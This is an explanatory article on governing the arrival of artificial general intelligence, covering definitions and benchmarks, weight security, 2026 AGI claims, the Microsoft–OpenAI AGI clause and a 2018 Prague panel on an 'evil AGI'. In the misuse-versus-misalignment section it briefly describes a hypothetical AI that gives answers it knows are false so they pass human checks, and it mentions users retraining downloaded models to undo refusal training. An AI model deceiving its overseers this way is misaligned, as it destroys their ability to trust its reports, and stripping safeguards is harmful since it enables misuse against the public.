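# Artificial general intelligence and the problem of governing its arrival

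## Basic terms and why the question is one of governance

A scientist has discovered how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most or all of the thinking work that people do. The scientist has also discovered that it can do only harm.

According to Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?*, an audience member asked a panel of AI experts in Prague in August 2018 what such a scientist ought to do. Part of the answer is a matter of individual conscience. But the harm would fall mostly on people who had no part in the discovery, so the case is also about governance, meaning the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that determine who may build, hold, release or use a technology, and on what conditions.

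### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one task, or a few very similar ones. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to write a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have no such limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. These include analysing data, writing and programming, but not physical work. Such a system could, for example, draw up a company's accounts, plan a chemistry experiment and argue a contract dispute, each as well as a person trained to do it. Researchers disagree about the exact wording of the definition and about whether the best current systems already meet it.

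Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. An example would be a system that outdid the leading research groups in physics, medicine and economics. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be small. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing the human level. They add that merely automating what people can already do, at much larger scale and speed, could produce results different in kind from anything people achieve. An example of such scale would be a hundred thousand copies of a competent chemist working day and night.

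### What there is to publish, steal or withhold

Engineers train present-day AI models rather than writing their rules by hand. They set up a neural network, which is a large number of simple processing units in connected layers, and use a training procedure to adjust the strengths of the connections. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights.

Bengio and colleagues describe AI development in stages. Developers collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network makes a mistake, the procedure changes the weights to make that mistake less likely. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model with more selective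 examples, and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Finally, they build software around it, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of that money has gone into producing the weights. Anyone who obtains a copy and has enough computing power to run it can use the model without having paid for its training.

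The scientist in the Prague question might therefore have either a method or a trained model. A method may fit into a paper or a few files of code, but no AGI exists until somebody pays for a training run. Publishing the method would give the capability to those who can afford the chips. Publishing the weights of a trained model would give it to a much larger group. The scientist could also keep the weights private and let people send requests over the internet, as most companies do with their strongest models. A company that does this can watch for abuse, correct faults for every user at once and cut off anyone it chooses.

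Developers lose all of this control once they release the weights. Websites that host models can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person can keep a private copy or find one elsewhere. Users can also retrain a downloaded model on harmful examples and so undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Developers are working on models that resist such tampering, but it is still uncertain how well their methods work against real attackers.

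Developers have to protect their models from theft. A thief could strip the safeguards from a leading model, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that act on a company. One review found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief would have no reason to disclose a theft, and the same review cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

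Some of a model's abilities can be copied even when the model is well guarded. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have made highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The student cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher to copy, but it can spread abilities that the teacher's owner meant to keep to itself.

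### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structural harm

The question in Prague covered both an AGI that is evil and an AGI that people can use only for evil. Shah and colleagues distinguish these two problems by asking who, if anyone, has the bad intent.

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm against the wishes of the company that built it, as when a hacker directs it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system's own aims lead it to knowingly cause harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks, although the system has learned that they are false. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias left over from training as well as outright deceit. An accident requires no bad intent. An AI agent that runs a power grid may overload a line and cause a power cut because it has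 no information that the line needs repair.

Earlier writers divided the risks differently. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the usual categories were misuse and accidents, and "accident" covered any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways, including harm from misalignment. They objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective for harms that arise from the situation in which people build and use a technology. In many such situations, they argue, a change in one party's behaviour would have little effect on the level of risk.

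Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

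A more recent case involves competition. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off, partly because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved a life, so the case is not purely structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that an apparent technical accident had causes in the market and in people's careers that better engineering alone would not have removed.

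Concentrated power is also a governance problem. If AI favours the companies that are already biggest, a few may gain monopolies without breaking any rule. With AGI the worry extends to governments, because one that alone controlled such a system might be able to ignore courts, voters and neighbouring states.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that solving misalignment may make misuse worse. They hold that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI, which does what people want of it, also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because some people want terrible things. They think alignment methods that don't make misuse easier are possible in principle. Many current methods plausibly do make it easier, so they count good governance among the essential protections.

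This bears on the Prague question. If the AGI is misaligned, even a criminal who understood it would have little reason to run it, and the danger comes from people who do not know what they have or who believe they can control it. A warning might help somewhat in that case. If the AGI is obedient but useful only for harm, there will be willing buyers, and a warning would advertise it to them.

### Why a private choice can be bad for the public

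An externality, in economics, is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any real risk.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by releasing a system. There is a 5% chance that the release causes a loss of 1,000, and the developer bears 1% of that loss, while the rest falls on other people. The expected results, which weigh each outcome by its probability, are:

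- for the developer: 10 − (5% × 1% × 1,000) = 10 − 0.5 = **+9.5**
- for society as a whole, developer included: 10 − (5% × 1,000) = 10 − 50 = **−40**

Even without malice, a developer that knows the exact probabilities but considers only its own gains and losses will release the system. A greater danger does little to change this. Release stops being worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster passes 1%, but the developer's own expected result stays positive until disaster is certain.

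A law that made the developer pay for more of the damage could make the release a bad choice for it, but with these figures its share would have to exceed 20% of the loss. The developer would then need to be able to pay more than 200, twenty times what it stood to gain. Few firms could do that, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to order the payment. This is one reason to have rules that apply before a release as well as after.

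The example leaves out any benefit to outsiders. If other people gained 60 from the system, society's expected result would be +20, and a ban would leave society worse off. Real AI systems have such benefits in medicine, research and other fields, so an externality alone does not prove that developers release too much. This complication does not arise in the Prague question, which assumes an AGI that can do only harm. That assumption is odd, because a machine able to do most human thinking should also be able to do some useful thinking.

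Bengio and colleagues find that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and have limited incentives to pay for measures that would help society absorb the harm. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legally required.

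Researchers give further reasons for not leaving the matter to the discoverer alone. A mistaken decision to publish cannot be undone. Other people may make the same discovery, in which case one scientist's silence gains time and perhaps nothing else. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best private ones. A developer that is afraid of finishing behind its rivals has a motive to cut its safety work short. Whoever holds a working AGI gains power over everyone who does not, even if the system never malfunctions.

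One argument against moving quickly on any of this is that rules made before the evidence is in may be useless or harmful, and can be hard to remove. But waiting for proof can leave society exposed, a tradeoff Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Shah and colleagues favor early precaution where the harm would be severe, because they consider it unacceptable to let such harm happen before deciding on a remedy. They also concede that a developer is badly placed to deal with structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions.

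Such institutions are hard to build. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose rules on every competitor at once, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority can do the same for countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that states can sometimes agree on shared rules anyway. This requires them to agree on limits, and to have the technical means to detect violations and the political will to punish them. The parties first need a common definition of the problem, and they do not yet have one for AGI.

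## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on fully automated military production and operations. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition.

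Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 or 2002 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book. The book defined AGI, without mentioning people, as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

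At the time, a small group of researchers used the phrase for their work. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that in the 1990s colleagues considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models, which learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived several years ago.

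Most people who use the term today want more than generality. They disagree about what to measure.

### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition focuses on whether machines could replace workers, which matters to employers and governments. It also requires autonomy, so a system that needs a person to check every step would not qualify.

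Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the charter rests on a value judgement. She told Information Age that the economic value of a task depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Looking after an elderly man takes the same skill whether his daughter or a hired carer does it, but only the carer's work has a price.

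The threshold can also move without any change in the machines. Clerks once earned a living doing sums. Machines now do nearly all of that arithmetic, and it is almost free, so nobody counts it as a large share of valuable work any more. If a machine took over half of today's paid tasks, the prices of those tasks might fall so far that most of the remaining value lay in the other half.

It is also unclear which work counts. The charter makes no exception for physical work such as plumbing or nursing. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. A program with no body that outperformed every lawyer and accountant could therefore meet the definition in Fortune but not the one in the charter.

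### Learning a new skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, adopts this approach in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

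In Chollet's first test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This takes a person about 30 seconds. Language models did badly at it for years, until OpenAI's models that reason at length before answering began to succeed in late 2024. A harder version, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes.

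These tests work only if the puzzles are new to the system. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model used the tests' own number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation concluded that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, after which the test measures how well the model has practised this type of puzzle.

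ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets a few keys and the ability to click, but no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by trying what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. The formula caps the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so a system that finishes only the first four of five levels can earn at most 10/15 of the game's marks, or about 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%.

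The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that any one person can finish every game. The human action count for a level comes only from people who completed that level, which makes it a stricter standard than the average visitor to the testing centre would set.

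A skill-learning definition covers what happens when the work changes, which the economic one leaves out. But the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were already writing software for paying customers, so the test was a poor measure of their usefulness or their power to do harm. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers one specific part of intelligence. Its games contain no language or facts about the world, and they don't require persuading, teaching or comforting anyone.

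### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, to avoid setting a single threshold for AGI. The performance scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), runs from no AI through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. A competent system does as well as the median skilled adult, a virtuoso system does as well as the top 1%, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 to be emerging AGI, roughly comparable to an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks.

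"Levels of AGI" also grades autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. This is useful for governance because the same model may be fairly safe as an adviser but dangerous when it acts alone. The scheme's weakness is that it does not specify the tasks. Someone still has to decide which tests establish the median skilled adult's performance, and how to grade a system that performs at virtuoso level in contract law but at a beginner's level in planning a week.

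*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts human tests to machines using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have developed from about a century of test results. Ten domains each count for 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

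| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
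| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A system's scores in each domain are more informative than its total score. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination rarely found in healthy people. Hendrycks and colleagues call this pattern jagged. Because the total is a sum, it can hide such a gap. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% and seem close to AGI, although it could not learn its job.

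The jaggedness also casts some doubt on the method. Short tests work well on people because someone who does well on some tasks usually does well on others. If that pattern fails for machines, a good result on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of how they will do on the rest.

The scoring also involves choices. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory was developed independently of AI, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the decisions about how to adapt the tests, weigh the domains and certify a pass were made for this definition and need disclosure. The same paper observes that the definition omits autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also excluded physical skills because they wanted to measure mental ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*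 (2026), this removes six of the sixteen broad abilities in one standard list, including touch, smell and movement.

The published scores stop with GPT-5 and don't cover the models of 2026. In a March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues say they think the earlier schemes cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose testing ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They would keep the test questions private and give them, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty.

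Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the people in the sample. Its performance would also be more even than most people's, since few people are above average at everything. The plan still needs more tests, because they find large gaps in the existing ones for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They are working with academics to fill those gaps.

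Much of the disagreement between these schemes is about which humans to compare machines with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues use people who finished secondary school. A model could qualify as AGI under Burnell and colleagues' standard years before it qualified under Morris and colleagues'.

### A formula without people in it

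In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, including a dog, a robot or a program unlike either. An IQ score would not work, because it only ranks a person within a population, and the population of machines changes with every new model.

They imagine an agent in an environment that gives it observations and rewards. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as food does when psychologists test animals. The agent's intelligence is then its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate, added up with weights:

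intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three environments, with K = 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and poor in the other two. Agent B is mediocre in all three.

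- Agent A: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = **0.525**
- Agent B: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.125 × 0.6) = 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = **0.475**

Agent A gets the higher intelligence score, although B does better in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average (0.57 against 0.43). A scores higher because it does better in the simplest environment, which carries more than half of the total weight.

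The example exaggerates somewhat, because the full measure includes far more complex environments than simple ones, and together they affect the score. But any single complex environment has almost no effect. One that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), and a hospital or a stock market would take far more bits. A machine could therefore score highly and still be useless in the places where people would want to use it or would fear it.

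Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects this justification. A preference for simple explanations does not seem enough to justify caring more about success in simple environments.

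The formula is also hard to apply, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from it is not straightforward. The formula only ranks agents, so someone would still have to decide what score counts as AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that he also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and not a single threshold. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

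Both men had made similar claims earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman as saying he was "70 to 80% there". Huang had already told an interviewer that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By his standard, an AGI may be unable to do what a large number of ordinary employees can do together.

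In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, examined the September claims and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The society notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra directly on several of the proposed ones. The proposed tests include ten tasks drawn up by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

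The society also points out that an achievement by one system is not evidence that another has general intelligence, even if the same company owns both. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

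The best evidence for Astra came from the skill-learning tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

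In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official set-up held back the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had scored 7.8% with a harness that, according to The Decoder, threw away its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a single set-up without special settings kept the comparison fair.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had done so too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. That comparison is the right one for ranking models, but it is less clear that 62.7% is the better measure of what Astra can do. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, although they note that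 a model then appears more intelligent whenever somebody improves the software around it. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On this one measure, it learned new games at least as efficiently as the people who finished them, but it was far more expensive. The full runs behind the two headline scores cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

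ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the foundation warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to efficiently learn *any* skill a human can acquire, and a few dozen grid games are a small sample of those skills. Withholding the label therefore does not move the goalposts, even though the foundation built the games to measure efficient learning.

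The other definitions give the claims less support. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. These results are strong, but they do not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work without supervision. Walsh was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson argued that nobody can judge the claims, because the field has no sufficiently stable definition.

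The claims had some outside support. Early in 2026 a comment in the journal *Nature*, which Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes at length, had argued that AGI already existed by reasonable standards, including Turing's. It defined AGI informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned better from it. Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

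The debate has continued with newer models. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and described testing it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His standard for AGI was matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work and most of what people do with each other.

When asked to devise a business, Fable screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before learning whether Fable could run the business. Fable also found an unsolved research question, gathered the data and wrote a paper on how company registrations respond to filing fees. The paper was better than Mollick expects from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182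 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. When Fable built a course on poetry, the first version was accurate but dreary, and the model did not detect the dreariness.

Mollick's verdict is "almost", or "Jagged AGI". He chose and judged his handful of example projects himself, so they are weak evidence for a general rate of success. But they suggest that most of the remaining failures are failures of judgement, which are harder to test for than wrong answers.

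### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences, according to wording quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion. According to Fortune, it reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early and use the declaration to end or change Microsoft's rights.

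The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute of that size. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (cited in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). An accountant can check that threshold, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow product with enough customers could reach it more easily than a far more capable system with strong competitors.

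In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. As Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Other terms still hung on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, ran until AGI.
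- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods ran until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft ran until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft still had one to doubt it. The panel would have had to answer a question researchers disagree on.

The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI will probably never be applied. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they signed an amended agreement, and the announcement by Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI. OpenAI published the same terms. Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may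 sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company said that the clause had been removed. Willison infers that it was from the phrase about technology progress, and the fixed dates make that the natural reading.

### Whether to keep the term

Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", even though OpenAI's charter states its mission in terms of AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is evidence for his view. With excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried a broad definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on dates.

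The case for dropping the term is strongest in regulation. If a law applied only to AGI, every developer could argue that its system fell just short, and the definitions are loose enough that most would succeed. A system can also have dangerous abilities before it has general ones. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk while outside experts were still disputing whether the model was AGI. Rules that name a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, would apply whether or not a system counted as AGI.

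There are reasons to keep the term "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues think that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would be a historic milestone, and that policymakers need a way to see it coming. A list of separate dangers may also leave out a machine that is moderately good at everything and can therefore carry out a long plan that would otherwise need many people to cooperate. Surveys of researchers cover closely related ideas, usually under other names and with their own wordings. Anyone who keeps the term for such purposes has to say each time which definition they mean and whom the machine has to match.

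The choice of definition has practical consequences for the scientist in the Prague question. Under the charter's definition, the sure way to find out whether a machine is an AGI is to release it into the economy and see how much work it does better than people, but then it would be released before anybody had decided whether it should be. Tests of learning or of separate mental abilities are narrower, but a laboratory can run them in private, while it can still contain the machine.

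## The question put to five experts in Prague in 2018

Most of the talks at the Prague conference were about how to build AGI. ILLC's *The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence 2018 (HLAI 2018)*, a notice from a logic institute at the University of Amsterdam, gives the dates as 22 to 25 August 2018 and lists the three established meetings that merged for the occasion. These meetings covered AGI, the combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and computer architectures inspired by biological minds. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* credits the merger to Tarek Besold, the general chair.

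GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, was the conference's local host. Marek Rosa founded it with money from his video-game studio. In *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, Rosa (2018) counted more than 500 attendees. GoodAI also organised the panel "AI Race and Societal Impacts", where the question about the evil AGI came up.

### The five answers

Near the end of the panel on Friday 24 August, an audience member asked the question. Futurism does not name this person or quote the question word for word. As its reporter, Dan Robitzski, retells it, a scientist has worked out how to build an AGI, but it is "evil or could only be used for malicious purposes". The scientist can publish the method, patent it so that nobody else may build the machine, or keep it secret and give up a fortune.

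Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that the scientist should publish immediately. Robitzski connects this with her earlier remark to him that no technology is evil, although some people will misuse it. If everyone had the algorithm, somebody might find a good use for it. The questioner then clarified that the panel should assume no good could ever come of the AGI. Futurism records no second answer from Siegelmann, so it would be unfair to count her as a supporter of publishing an AGI that can only do harm.

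Irakli Beridze headed the centre for AI and robotics at UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. He answered, "Don't publish it!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, agreed and added that scientists have to think about the impact they will have.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, compared AGI to a grenade, which nobody should hand to a small child but a trained soldier could perhaps be trusted with. He urged the AI community to leave dangerous algorithms only in the most trustworthy hands.

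Tak Lo, a partner at Zeroth.ai, which invests in young AI companies, offered to buy the AGI. The sale would relieve the scientist of the ethical burden, and Lo would handle the rest. The audience laughed. Robitzski thought Lo was at least half joking, perhaps at his own expense, since Lo had argued earlier that day that private investors should drive AI forward. Robitzski also thought a sale was one of the most likely outcomes if the situation ever arose.

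None of the five is on record as telling the scientist to destroy the work, or to report it to a government.

These answers are weak evidence of what experts believe. Each was a remark of a sentence or two at the end of a long discussion, and one was probably a joke. They also come from only some of the panel. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists nine invited guests, who joined five prize winners from the company's competition on how to avoid a reckless race to AGI. Turchin was a prize winner, and the other four quoted speakers were guests. The guests not quoted include Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Virginia Dignum of TU Delft.

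The organisers point to only one published account of the answers, Robitzski's article. GoodAI and Rosa both link to it without correcting anything, which is mildly reassuring. GoodAI also put some of the videos from the session online.

### A hostile machine and an obedient one

Robitzski retells the question as being about either a hostile AGI with harmful aims of its own "or" an obedient one that does what its user says but for some reason is useful only to malicious people. The "or" may be Robitzski's, and the questioner may have had only one of these machines in mind.

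A hostile AGI is as dangerous to a hospital director who switches it on to help with diagnosis as it is to a terrorist who switches it on to attack a city. The danger from an obedient AGI, however, depends on who gives the orders, so it makes sense to look for a safe owner.

Turchin's and Lo's answers apply only to an obedient AGI. A soldier can carry a grenade safely because the grenade has no plans of its own. An investor who buys an AGI expects it to work for him, and if it is hostile, the purchase is a disaster for him.

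"Don't publish" is sensible advice for both machines, and it may be enough for a hostile AGI that exists only as a method on paper. If the hostile machine is already running in the laboratory, the scientist also has to decide whether to switch it off and whom to warn. Neither Beridze nor Ó hÉigeartaigh is quoted on those decisions.

Several other speakers in Prague seem to have worried more about people than about machines. For another article, Futurism asked five of them what they found most unsettling about the future of AI, and none mentioned a machine with harmful aims of its own. Beridze named the pace of development, and criminals and terrorist organisations that might use AI to disrupt large systems or do "pure harm". John Langford of Microsoft named automated drones. Kenneth Stanley, of Uber and the University of Central Florida, was concerned about people using AI to hurt others,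 and Siegelmann mentioned bad people. Tomas Mikolov of Facebook was concerned about start-ups selling AI that did not exist yet.

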